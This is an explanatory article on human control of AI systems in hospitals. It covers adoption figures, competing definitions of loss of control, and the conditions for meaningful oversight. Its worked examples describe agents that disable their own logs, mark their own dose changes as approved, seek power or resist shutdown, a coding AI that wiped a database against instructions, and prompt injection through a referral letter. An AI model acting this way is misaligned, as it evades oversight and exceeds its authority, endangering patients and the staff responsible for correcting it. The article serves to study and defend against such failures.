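# Keeping human control of AI systems in hospitals and other critical institutions

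## What AI systems run in hospitals, and what would it mean to control them?

Most American hospitals now run software that estimates which patients are about to get worse, reads scans or writes clinical notes, and some have begun to let software carry out whole tasks in the patient record. Human control of these systems means that the people responsible for them can reliably direct what they do, correct their errors and stop them if necessary.

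Hospitals are critical institutions, like power grids, water utilities and large health insurers. People depend on them for essential services and cannot replace them at short notice. A patient on a ventilator, for example, cannot simply go to another hospital. A critical institution can therefore hurt people by stopping as well as by making mistakes, which complicates the simplest safety measure, switching off a faulty system. In a hospital, that system may be the one that puts a probable brain bleed at the top of the radiologist's list. If staff have not kept up another way of doing this, switching the system off can hurt patients too.

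### Four kinds of system

A risk score is a number that software computes from the electronic health record, the hospital's digital file on each patient. A typical one uses vital signs and blood tests to estimate the chance that an inpatient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software raises an alert when the score passes a set threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold, and lowering it catches more cases but also produces more false alarms, which can overwhelm staff. An alert doesn't change the patient's treatment until a nurse or doctor acts on it.

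A hospital might run an image reader on every chest X-ray to mark a probable collapsed lung for the radiologist. Some image readers also reorder the radiologist's queue, which is already a small action because a scan that moves down the list waits longer.

Text generators use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce new text. Hospitals mainly use them for ambient documentation, in which the tool records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to review. Other tools draft replies to patients' messages or discharge summaries. Unlike a false alarm, an error that the doctor misses stays in the signed note, and the next doctor reads it as fact.

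An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software as tools and making changes in it. The evidence map *AI agents in clinical practice* distinguishes agents, which pass commands to other programs, from earlier tools, which gave the user something to look at. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, divide an agent's work into planning, action, reflection and memory. The agent splits a goal into steps, carries them out through tools, checks the results and keeps the context for next time. Their example is an agent with the goal of optimising a patient's anticoagulation, which is treatment with drugs that keep blood from clotting. It retrieves the guidelines, assesses the bleeding risk, checks for interactions with other drugs and recommends a monitoring schedule.

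The system in that example only makes a recommendation. Dinc and Ardic consider the distinction between recommending and executing critical, and they say current medical agents mostly do preparatory work while people make the final decisions.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to handle repeat prescriptions for its outpatient clinics. When a patient's supply runs low, the agent opens the record, reads the drug list and the latest blood tests, and checks for interactions. If everything is in order, it renews the prescription at the same dose and sends it to the pharmacy without waiting for a person to approve it. If something has changed, for example if a woman on a blood-pressure tablet has weaker kidneys than last year, it drafts a proposal for a lower dose, which takes effect only if a doctor or pharmacist approves it.

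Utah has let companies try AI prescription renewal on real patients. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled drugs or change a treatment plan. The pilot started with 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). A second company, August AI, has approval for a similar service, which also may not change doses, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

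The invented agent goes further than the Utah pilots with its dose proposals, and it has more direct access to the patient's data. It works inside the health record that a patient's usual provider keeps and writes to it, while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require Doctronic to have access to that record. Utah's hospitals may eventually use agents like the invented one. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed framework agreements that let their departments propose their own pilots, each subject to state approval.

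### How many hospitals use them

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's survey of hospital information technology. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed the 2025 answers of 2,203 non-federal acute care hospitals and weighted them to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used AI of some kind. Predictive AI, which covers risk scores and image readers, had reached 69%, and generative AI, which covers the text generators, 77%. By use, the shares were:

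| Kind of system | Use | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score | Predicting inpatients' risks or health trajectories | 70% |
| Risk score | Identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 59% |
| Image reader | Assisting in the interpretation of medical images | 55% |
| Text generator | Ambient documentation | 73% |
| Text generator | Messages to patients through the online portal | 42% |
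| Text generator | Discharge summaries | 34% |
| Agent | No category in the questionnaire | n/a |

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, the response rate was 55%, and a hospital that uses a tool on one ward counts the same as one that uses it everywhere. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI integrated with the health record in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, rather than the headline 77%, so the share with integrated tools nearly doubled in one year.

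Data that do not rely on hospitals' answers about their AI also show this pattern. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) used data from Epic, the largest American vendor of health records, and found that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic's system had adopted an ambient documentation tool by June 2025. The paper counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed or was installing such a tool, which probably inflates the figure somewhat. Three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations.

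Richwine and colleagues also found that, among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used models from third-party developers, 61% used models from the company that supplies their health record, and only 29% reported developing any themselves. Most of these hospitals therefore have to control a product that another company builds. Patients have the fewest alternatives at "critical access hospitals", the American category for small, mostly rural hospitals far from any other. After adjustment for size, finances and other characteristics, these hospitals were about 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but showed no significant difference in their use of generative AI.

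The evidence on agents is much thinner. The most quoted numbers come from a survey for Imprivata, a digital security company, reported in Axios (Bettelheim 2026, *Health care's emerging risk*). The survey covered 250 officials responsible for security and AI strategy in health care. It found that 28% of organisations had agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Of the respondents, 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department, and 88% expected agents to work with at least some autonomy.

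Imprivata sells a product for securing and governing AI agents in hospitals, so it gains when hospital executives worry about ungoverned agents. The 72% is the share of officials who reported that unapproved deployment happens, not the share of deployments that lack approval, and it covers "AI tools" as well as agents. The 28% is better evidence that hospitals have agents than of how many they have or what those agents do. According to *Agentic AI in Dermatology*, agents at Ochsner Health continuously review the lists of patients under primary care providers, and Duke Health intends to use agents in cardiology to handle scheduling requests and connect patients to clinical trials. Both uses are much less risky than having an agent renew prescriptions. But the risk depends as much on what an agent can access as on its assigned task. Bettelheim notes that an agent with broad access to records,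 billing and communications could remove information, change passwords or modify doctors' orders.

### Control as a loop

A nurse running an insulin drip tries to keep the patient's blood sugar within a certain range. She sets the pump, measures the blood sugar some time later, compares it with the range and adjusts the pump. Engineers call this a control loop. The nurse is the controller, the patient's blood sugar is the controlled process, setting the pump is a control action, and the measurement is feedback. The nurse also chooses each action based on her understanding of how the patient is doing and how insulin affects him. If the meter reads wrong, the line has slipped out of the vein, or she believes the patient has eaten when he has not, she can follow every procedure correctly and still lose control of his blood sugar.

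Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply this scheme to AI. They take it from a school of safety engineering that explains accidents as failures of control and looks for those failures with a formal hazard analysis. They say AI can be either the controller or the controlled process. The invented prescription agent is the controller in an inner loop, where it reads blood tests and renews drugs, and at the same time the controlled process in an outer loop, where the hospital's staff are the controllers.

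Most of the ways human control can fail are in the outer loop. Staff can approve or refuse the agent's proposals, change its rules, narrow its access or shut it off. They get feedback from the agent's log, the renewals they sample, calls from puzzled pharmacists and, eventually, patients who become ill. Without feedback, staff won't know when to use the off switch. Feedback is not enough if they can't act on it, as when a pharmacist sees the same mistake every week but only the vendor can change the setting that causes it. Staff may also have an outdated understanding of the agent. For example, they may believe it still checks kidney function before every renewal, when the last update removed that check.

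Barrett and colleagues stress that a system can leave its safe limits while every component works as designed. For example, a patient may have her blood tests at another clinic, which does not send the results over. The agent correctly reads the latest result in her record as normal, but that result is fourteen months old. The pharmacist who checks the prescription renewal sees the same result, so the patient gets a drug that her kidneys no longer clear.

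They also point out that a person who gives the right instruction too late, or keeps it up for too long, has failed to control the process, and that both errors are more likely because AI works faster than people. A wrong rule in a busy agent could produce hundreds of renewals before the morning meeting. Barrett and colleagues developed their scheme only for a simple loop, in which people control a process that contains an AI, and left systems of several agents to future work. They do not claim that it beats other methods, but it fits one agent in one hospital well enough.

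### Where the person sits

A person in the loop approves each output before it takes effect. In the first phase of Doctronic's pilot, for example, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, so the rate may not hold up. The disagreements still show why prior approval matters, since in the later phases some renewals that physicians disagreed with could reach the patient before any physician had looked at them. The drawback is that every case needs a clinician's attention, and sparing clinicians that work is much of the reason for having the system.

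A person on the loop lets the AI act and watches, ready to step in. This works only if the person can see the action while there is still time to undo it. For example, a pharmacist monitoring the agent's prescription renewals can cancel one before the dispensary fills it, but can't undo it once the patient has taken the drug.

People above the loop decide which drugs the agent may renew and for how long, which patients it must not handle, and when it must hand over a case. They judge the agent by its overall results and may never see an individual prescription. Barrett and colleagues place several such layers above the people who run a system day to day, from managers and executives up to regulators and the law.

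One pilot moves through these positions within months. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes how Nolla Health, a New York company, uses AI to prescribe eight acne creams and gels through an app in Utah. A physician reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, once a week. After that, a physician spot-checks at least 10% each month. At every stage, the prescriptions carry a clinician's name, although no clinician writes them.

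Under weekly review, the physician is closer to being above the loop than on it, because they can correct the next prescription but cannot stop one the patient may have been using for days. That may be acceptable for acne cream, and Nolla's chief executive argues that the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. With a blood thinner, a week's delay could mean a serious bleed before anyone had checked the prescription. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI practising on its own can meet the standards that apply to doctors. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, found a related worry in the literature that human oversight of such systems becomes a procedure with little substance.

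The invented hospital has someone in each position. A doctor or pharmacist approves every dose change. A duty pharmacist watches the renewals and can hold one back or halt the agent. The hospital's medicines committee decides which drugs the agent may renew. If the duty pharmacist goes home at six and the agent keeps running, nobody is on the loop for the renewals it sends overnight.

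## How does loss of control differ from misuse and from malfunction?

Suppose the prescription agent sends out forty wrong renewals one night while no pharmacist is watching. This is a malfunction if a software fault caused them, and misuse if someone using a stolen password did. Whatever the cause, the hospital has also lost control of the agent if nobody could have stopped it before patients took the tablets.

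Misuse is harm that a person intends or knowingly risks by using an AI system. A malfunction is a system's failure to do what its makers built it to do, whether or not people can still correct or stop it. Loss of control is harder to define. Some definitions include an AI system's prescription that a pharmacist cancels a minute later, while others include only catastrophes.

### The main definitions

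The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, has the strictest of the widely used definitions of loss of control. It limits the term to cases in which general-purpose AI systems, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase the new edition's summary still uses. A hospital might know exactly how to remove a runaway agent, by rebuilding every server from backups, but find the cost ruinous. That case would fit the 2026 wording but arguably not the older one.

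The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that developers can use to meet their duties under the AI Act, according to a statement by its chairs on a Future of Life Institute website. The Code describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", a definition that does not require the loss to be lasting. As quoted by Barrett and colleagues, it also names possible sources of the risk, including deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

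RAND, an American research organisation, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences (quoted in Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026, *Reframing AI Loss of Control*).

The broadest definition of loss of control is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. These range from subverting a shutdown mechanism to deviating from rules that the operators have set. If the medicines committee capped renewals at 60 days and the agent issued one for 90, that would qualify even if the duty pharmacist cancelled it at once. The bill's duties would fall on developers of very large models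 rather than on the hospitals that buy them.

California's SB 53 makes loss of control one of the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report, according to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. But Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code defines the term completely enough to guide consistent oversight. A newer bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident but does not define loss of control.

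| Definition | What has happened | Must control be hard or impossible to regain? | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI operates outside anyone's control | Yes | General-purpose AI |
| EU Code of Practice | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | No | General-purpose AI |
| RAND | Oversight does not adequately constrain the AI | No, but the consequences may be catastrophic | Autonomous, general-purpose AI |
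| U.S. Senate bill | The AI shows any of seven behaviours, including breaking an operator's rule | No | Any AI model, program or tool |
| California's SB 53 | No complete definition | Unclear | The most advanced models |

Stix and colleagues illustrate the disagreement about reversibility with an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This counts as loss of control under a literal reading of the EU Code, because the users could not reliably direct the system, but not under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because the users easily regained control.

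Researchers also disagree about how capable the AI has to be. Stix and colleagues found that some writers reserve the term "loss of control" for systems more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Chin and colleagues require much less capability. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose it through disruption alone, without the AI gaining control of anything. On that view, doctors could lose control over treatment if software scrambled their hospital's drug records.

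Control also differs from oversight. Staff who see a mistake but can't correct it have oversight without control, while a hospital that automatically caps daily renewals keeps some control even when nobody is watching.

For hospitals, the most awkward difference between definitions of loss of control is whose control counts. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that the system be outside anyone's control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) takes the developer's point of view instead. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative, so one group can have it while another has lost it. If a vendor can halt an agent from its own offices but nobody answers when the hospital calls at two in the morning, the hospital has lost control for the night, even though the agent doesn't meet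 the International AI Safety Report's definition.

For a hospital, loss of control is best defined as a state in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. One error that a reviewer overlooks is not enough to make control unreliable. A temporary loss of control still counts, though it is less serious than a permanent one. Other industries use the term at least as loosely. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean an aircraft's deviation from its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

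### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, the AI's behaviour undermines human control. For example, an agent might switch off its own log, or mark its dose changes as already approved so that they never reach a pharmacist. A badly designed reward for clearing the queue quickly could produce this behaviour, even if the agent has nothing like a wish to escape.

Uuk and colleagues focus on a more worrying version, in which a system seeks power. The theory is that resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to acquire resources and resist shutdown. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to power-seeking, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. For each study, three of them independently judged whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether the results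 would carry over to real use.

The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a grade of the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study did well on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The systems covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so we can probably infer little from the verdict about the newest agents.

In passive loss of control, people stop exercising control that they formally hold. Uuk and colleagues, who leave this form out of their assessment, say it happens when organisations hand over decisions because of competition or trust in the AI, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for people to oversee. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a more everyday version. As agents prove useful, their operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority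 that they never meant to give. This account is based on expert judgement, drawn partly from interviews with 14 experts, rather than on measurement.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restricts its section on loss of control to the active form and covers over-reliance mostly under risks to human autonomy. That makes sense for a report on the most advanced AI, but it would be a bad way to organise a hospital's safety work. Passive loss can happen without advanced AI, when busy pharmacists stop checking an agent that is usually right. It also makes active loss harder to notice, because a pharmacist who no longer reads the log won't see that entries are missing.

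Either form can be sudden or slow. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a quick, open takeover from a gradual build-up of weaknesses, after which a trigger causes a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* describes gradual loss as the most likely.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify the definitions of loss of control by examining what writers mean by the term. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

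They placed these 12 on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people the event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes preventing further harmful actions by the AI and stopping the effects of actions it has already taken. Interrupting the harm from the prescription agent would mean switching off the agent and recalling the tablets.

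From this they derived three degrees:

- A **deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- A **bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A **strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

Eight of the scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. The line between a deviation and a bounded loss is about $1.4 billion in damage. A 2011 American assessment of homeland security threats used a threshold of $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, which Stix and colleagues adapted and adjusted for inflation.

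They acknowledge that none of the boundaries is exact, that an event can cascade from one degree into the next, and that economic damage may not be the best proxy. Extinction scenarios may be over-represented because their cost is easier to calculate. They also note that loss of control can be so gradual that nobody can say when it happened.

The biggest problem is with the persistence axis. The scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same economic figure for persistence and severity. They consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12 cases. But using one figure means the graph can't show a brief disaster or a minor harm that nobody can stop, and its points are not evidence that severity and persistence are correlated.

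If an agent's errors killed thirty hospital patients over a month while staff tried and failed to stop it, the damage would probably stay below $1.4 billion. By cost, this would rank as a deviation, even though it was not easy to contain. That threshold suits a national government. A hospital can keep the two axes but needs to judge them separately and on its own scale.

### Three questions for sorting cases

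Three questions separate most cases of misuse, malfunction and loss of control:

1. Did a person intend the harm or knowingly risk it?
2. Did the system act outside what its operators authorised?
3. Could they correct or stop it in time?

Harm is misuse if someone intended it or knowingly risked it. It is a loss of control if the operators could not reliably have corrected or stopped the system in time. It is a malfunction if the system did its job badly and nobody meant it to, and a malfunction may also be a loss of control.

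Asking whether an agent exceeded its authority helps locate the cause of an incident, but is not enough to classify the incident as loss of control, misuse or malfunction. If the agent exceeded its authority, the limits on it failed. But an agent can also propose a dangerous dose while acting within its authority, in which case the problem lies in its accuracy, in the task people gave it or in how they supervised it.

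The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) defines loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised constraints that an operator can no longer prevent or limit the outcome. This definition works for active loss of control but misses the passive form, in which the agent may never break a rule.

The phrase "in time" comes from Carlucci and colleagues, who studied coding agents inside AI companies. They define loss of control there as being unable to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. In the hospital, that time is much shorter for a blood thinner than for an acne cream.

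The table applies the questions to six variants of the prescription agent.

| What happens | Did a person intend or knowingly risk the harm? | Did the agent exceed its authority? | Could staff correct or stop it in time? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes too high a dose and a pharmacist refuses it | No | No | Yes | Malfunction |
| A thief logs in as a nurse and has the agent renew drugs for him to sell | Yes | No, it may make renewals of this kind | Yes, if someone notices and blocks the login | Misuse |
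| An outsider hides instructions in a referral letter and the agent follows them | Yes, the outsider | Yes | Depends on how soon staff notice | Misuse and malfunction, plus loss of control if staff can't stop it in time |
| The agent changes doses by itself and marks them as approved | No | Yes | No, the changes never reach a reviewer | Malfunction and active loss of control |
| Managers tell the agent to let expensive prescriptions lapse, knowing that some patients will go without | Yes | No | Yes, but the managers choose not to | Misuse |
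| Staff approve every dose change without reading it | Usually not | No | Only on paper | Passive loss of control |

The managers are in charge of the agent, and it does exactly what they want. Better control of the agent would only make it carry out their harmful goal more faithfully. The doctors might still have lost control in Chin and colleagues' sense if the prescriptions lapse and they cannot override the managers' rule.

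The staff who approve everything unread may not have harmed anyone yet, because every proposal so far may have been correct. But if the agent proposes a fatal dose tomorrow, they will approve it. Barrett and colleagues note that some researchers count loss of control as a harm in itself, while the more common view is that it creates a dangerous state that may lead to harm. The common view is more useful in a hospital because it gives staff a reason to look for loss of control before a patient is hurt.

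### Where the categories overlap

A hijacked agent is the hardest case to classify. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a website, database or document that an agent will read, and the agent treats them as commands. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses this in its section on malfunctions, although the attacker acts deliberately, and returns to attacks on AI systems in its section on cyberattacks. Both placements are reasonable, because the attacker misuses the agent and the agent malfunctions by failing to separate the text it should read from the orders it should follow. The attack is hard to defend against because the text comes from outside sources that neither the hospital nor the developer controls.

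Whether a hijacking is also a loss of control depends on the definition. The International AI Safety Report's wording doesn't clearly cover it, because an agent steered by an attacker is still under someone's control. But the people responsible for the agent can't direct it, and if they also can't stop it before it does damage, they have lost control as far as patients are concerned. Military usage supports this broader reading, since Stix and colleagues found that in defence the term can mean an adversary taking control of an autonomous weapon.

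People can also cause a loss of control on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that someone might direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. It adds that some people might remove restrictions for ethical reasons after becoming emotionally attached to an AI system. In a hospital, a practical motive seems more likely, such as an employee switching off the approval step to clear a backlog before a holiday. This is misuse if the employee knows it could hurt patients, and it is also a loss of control if the agent then makes changes that nobody can catch in time.

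The same goes for passive loss. Staff who slip into approving everything don't usually mean to put anyone at risk. But if a manager sees that pharmacists spend two seconds on each approval, knows that nobody can check a dose in that time, and raises the daily quota anyway, his decision is misuse because he is knowingly risking harm, even though the pharmacists' behaviour hasn't changed.

Malfunction and loss of control overlap the most. The International AI Safety Report puts both unreliability and loss of control under "risks from malfunctions", but separates them by severity and by whether the AI undermines oversight. Barrett and colleagues' safety engineering account separates them less, since it treats control as lost whenever a system with controls leaves its safe limits. An undetected overdose would then be a loss of control simply because it happened. This approach is useful for investigating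 accidents because it leads people to look for the missing check instead of stopping at the faulty part. But it is too broad as a definition, because it puts an agent that makes one bad mistake in the same category as an agent that nobody can stop.

Loss of control can also happen without any malfunction. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that an institution deploys legitimately but that pushes its task beyond the intended limits, and they argue that AI already has the capabilities this requires. A hospital could also lose control of an agent just by giving it more work than the hospital's pharmacists can check.

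### Why the label matters

Misuse calls for access limits and deterrence. To stop the thief, the hospital needs individual logins, prompt removal of accounts when people leave, and records that make it likely he will be caught. Testing the agent's accuracy further would not have helped, because it renewed exactly what he asked for. A malfunction calls for testing and repair. If the agent misreads kidney results, someone has to find the fault, fix it and check the patients it has already affected. Threatening staff with punishment won't fix the software.

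Loss of control calls for limits on what the agent can do and a way to stop it. The hospital might cap the number of renewals per hour, keep the agent from marking its own changes as approved, and make sure someone on every shift can halt it. For passive loss, the hospital also has to give reviewers enough time to disagree with the agent. If it only corrects the dose table that exposed the problem, and staff still approve everything unread, the next fault will reach patients the same way.

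When the cause is still unclear, limits on action are usually the best place to start. A cap on renewals works equally well against a thief, a hijacker or a software bug, so nobody has to identify the cause first. Stix and colleagues also favour limits, partly because researchers don't yet agree on which AI capabilities would lead to loss of control. But limits do little against the managers in the table, because the managers set them.

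The label can also determine who hears about an event and how quickly they respond. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and recommends that governments and developers agree on a shared definition. Until they do, a hospital has to set its own threshold. For example, it could declare an emergency if the agent is still sending prescriptions ten minutes after staff try to halt it.

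### Does every glitch count?

Under a broad enough definition, every glitch is a loss of control. The Senate bill's definition, for example, covers an agent that breaks an operator's rule by filing a note under the wrong heading. Stix and colleagues worry that this leads to "crying wolf," where people who hear the term applied to every minor failure may come to dismiss loss of control as a remote and speculative threat.

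They respond by sorting events by degree and no longer counting deviations as loss of control. They argue that the drafters of the EU Code probably didn't mean to include small failures, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market. This is a good argument about the Code. They also point out that none of the 12 concrete scenarios was small enough to be a deviation, but this is weaker evidence. People who write about AI disasters naturally choose large ones, so their choice doesn't show where loss of control begins.

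*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) narrows the term "loss of control" further, to catastrophic and existential cases, on the grounds that these need different treatment and more urgency. That definition may be right for national emergency planners, but a hospital that adopted it would have no term for an agent that its staff couldn't stop for six hours, and probably no plan for one.

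Treating loss of control as a matter of degree answers the objection, provided that the degrees measure control as well as damage. When a pharmacist refuses a wrong dose, no control has been lost, because the safeguard worked. Staff did lose control of the agent that ran for six hours against their wishes, even if every prescription it sent was correct. The loss was still small if the hospital could keep treating its patients by other means. Chin and colleagues make the general point that people can lose control at a lower, less crucial level without losing it at a higher one.

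Deviations are worth recording anyway, because Stix and colleagues think some may be early warnings of something worse. Changes that have not yet caused an error are also worth recording. For example, if halting the agent took two minutes in January and takes forty in June, the hospital should find out why.

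## What makes human oversight real, and what does the law require?

Regulators usually respond to the risk of losing control by putting a clinician in the loop. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). But a rule that requires only a person's approval does not distinguish staff who check each dose change from staff who approve every one unread.

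### Tracking and tracing

The same problem came up earlier with weapons that choose their own targets. People who worried about these weapons called for "meaningful human control", partly because they feared a responsibility gap, in which a machine kills the wrong people and nobody is clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out that policy-makers and engineers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and tried to lay the foundations of one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

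They started from "guidance control", an idea from the philosophical debate on free will. According to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, people have the kind of control that makes them responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A man whose arm jerks during a seizure lacks this control, because his arm would have jerked whatever reasons he had to keep it still.

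Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the situation. One test is whether the system would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. Suppose a woman with terminal cancer agrees with her doctor to stop taking her cholesterol tablets, and the doctor writes this in the notes. If the prescription agent keeps renewing the tablets because they are still on the drug list, it follows its rules but does not meet the tracking condition.

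*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with classical control engineering, which focuses on the causal link between controller and machine. A pharmacist who approves every proposal without reading it has that link, since no dose changes without her click, but her clicks don't make the outcome depend on any reason. Conversely, an agent that nobody is watching can satisfy tracking by reliably stopping whenever the patient's doctor would have good reason to stop it.

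The condition is hard to apply because someone has to decide whose reasons count. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, points out that this means settling which norms and values the system should follow. If managers tell the agent to let expensive prescriptions lapse, it tracks the managers' reasons but not the patients'. The theory can describe that disagreement but not resolve it, so the hospital has to decide whose reasons the agent should track.

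Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and how it may affect people. They must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results. They don't have to be present when the system acts. Philosophers reason the same way about a drunk driver, who can't respond to reasons at the moment of the crash but is still to blame because they earlier decided to drink and drive.

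A hospital can fail to meet this condition even with many competent people involved. The vendor's engineer may understand the model but not the ward. The pharmacist may know the patients but be unaware that the last update removed the kidney check, and the medicines committee may have approved the agent based on a four-page summary. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, found that writers named only four kinds of actor as in control, and that they named clinicians very often. Yet clinicians often know the least about how the product works.

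### Four conditions for a reviewer

Tracking and tracing don't tell a hospital how to organise a pharmacist's working day. A more practical list comes from a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises it, a clinician's judgement protects patients only under four conditions:

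1. **Knowledge** of the system.
2. **Time** to assess its output.
3. **Authority** to challenge its recommendations.
4. **Practical ability to intervene.**

All four conditions have to hold at once. A junior pharmacist may see that a proposed dose is wrong and have time to say so, but lack the authority to overrule a senior doctor's settings. A senior doctor has that authority, but it is of little use if nobody has shown her the menu with the only button that cancels a renewal. The commentary therefore recommends that hospitals plan for these conditions from a system's purchase to its retirement instead of relying on individual vigilance.

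*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* gives a similar list but replaces the commentary's requirement for time with "cognitive space". This is a useful correction, because it is harder to think in four minutes between two alarms than in four quiet minutes. The paper also recommends that clinicians be able to reverse the consequences of a decision as well as the decision itself. For the prescription agent, that means being able to recall tablets as well as cancel renewals.

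*Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) adds independence, meaning the reviewer can reach a judgement without relying on the AI's. The four conditions don't guarantee this. A doctor with enough time and full authority may still start from the proposed dose and look only for reasons to accept it, and experiments on reviewers suggest this is a real problem. A hospital could require some reviewers to write down the dose they would choose before they see the agent's, though this takes more time.

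A bigger gap is that all these conditions concern one reviewer looking at one case. In *Who's really in the loop*, a Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that human review works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. One reason is that AI can spread existing inequities on a large scale, while the usual picture of oversight assumes a single neutral reviewer. If a risk score slightly underestimates the danger for older women from one immigrant group, each score may look reasonable to the nurse who reads it. Noticing the pattern would require comparing thousands of patients, which is a job for the hospital or the vendor rather than the nurse.

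### How much time does review take?

Time is the easiest condition to measure, and managers can check it before they buy anything. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, says that an AI system at a large health insurer may generate thousands of recommendations a day, each waiting for a person to review it. Suppose there are 2,000, and a proper check takes four minutes: long enough to open the file, read the doctor's letter and compare the request with the policy. The number of reviewers is then

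$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 4 \text{ minutes}}{480 \text{ minutes per shift}} \approx 16.7$$

or about 17 full-time people who never take a break. If the work arrives seven days a week and each person works five, the insurer needs about 24.

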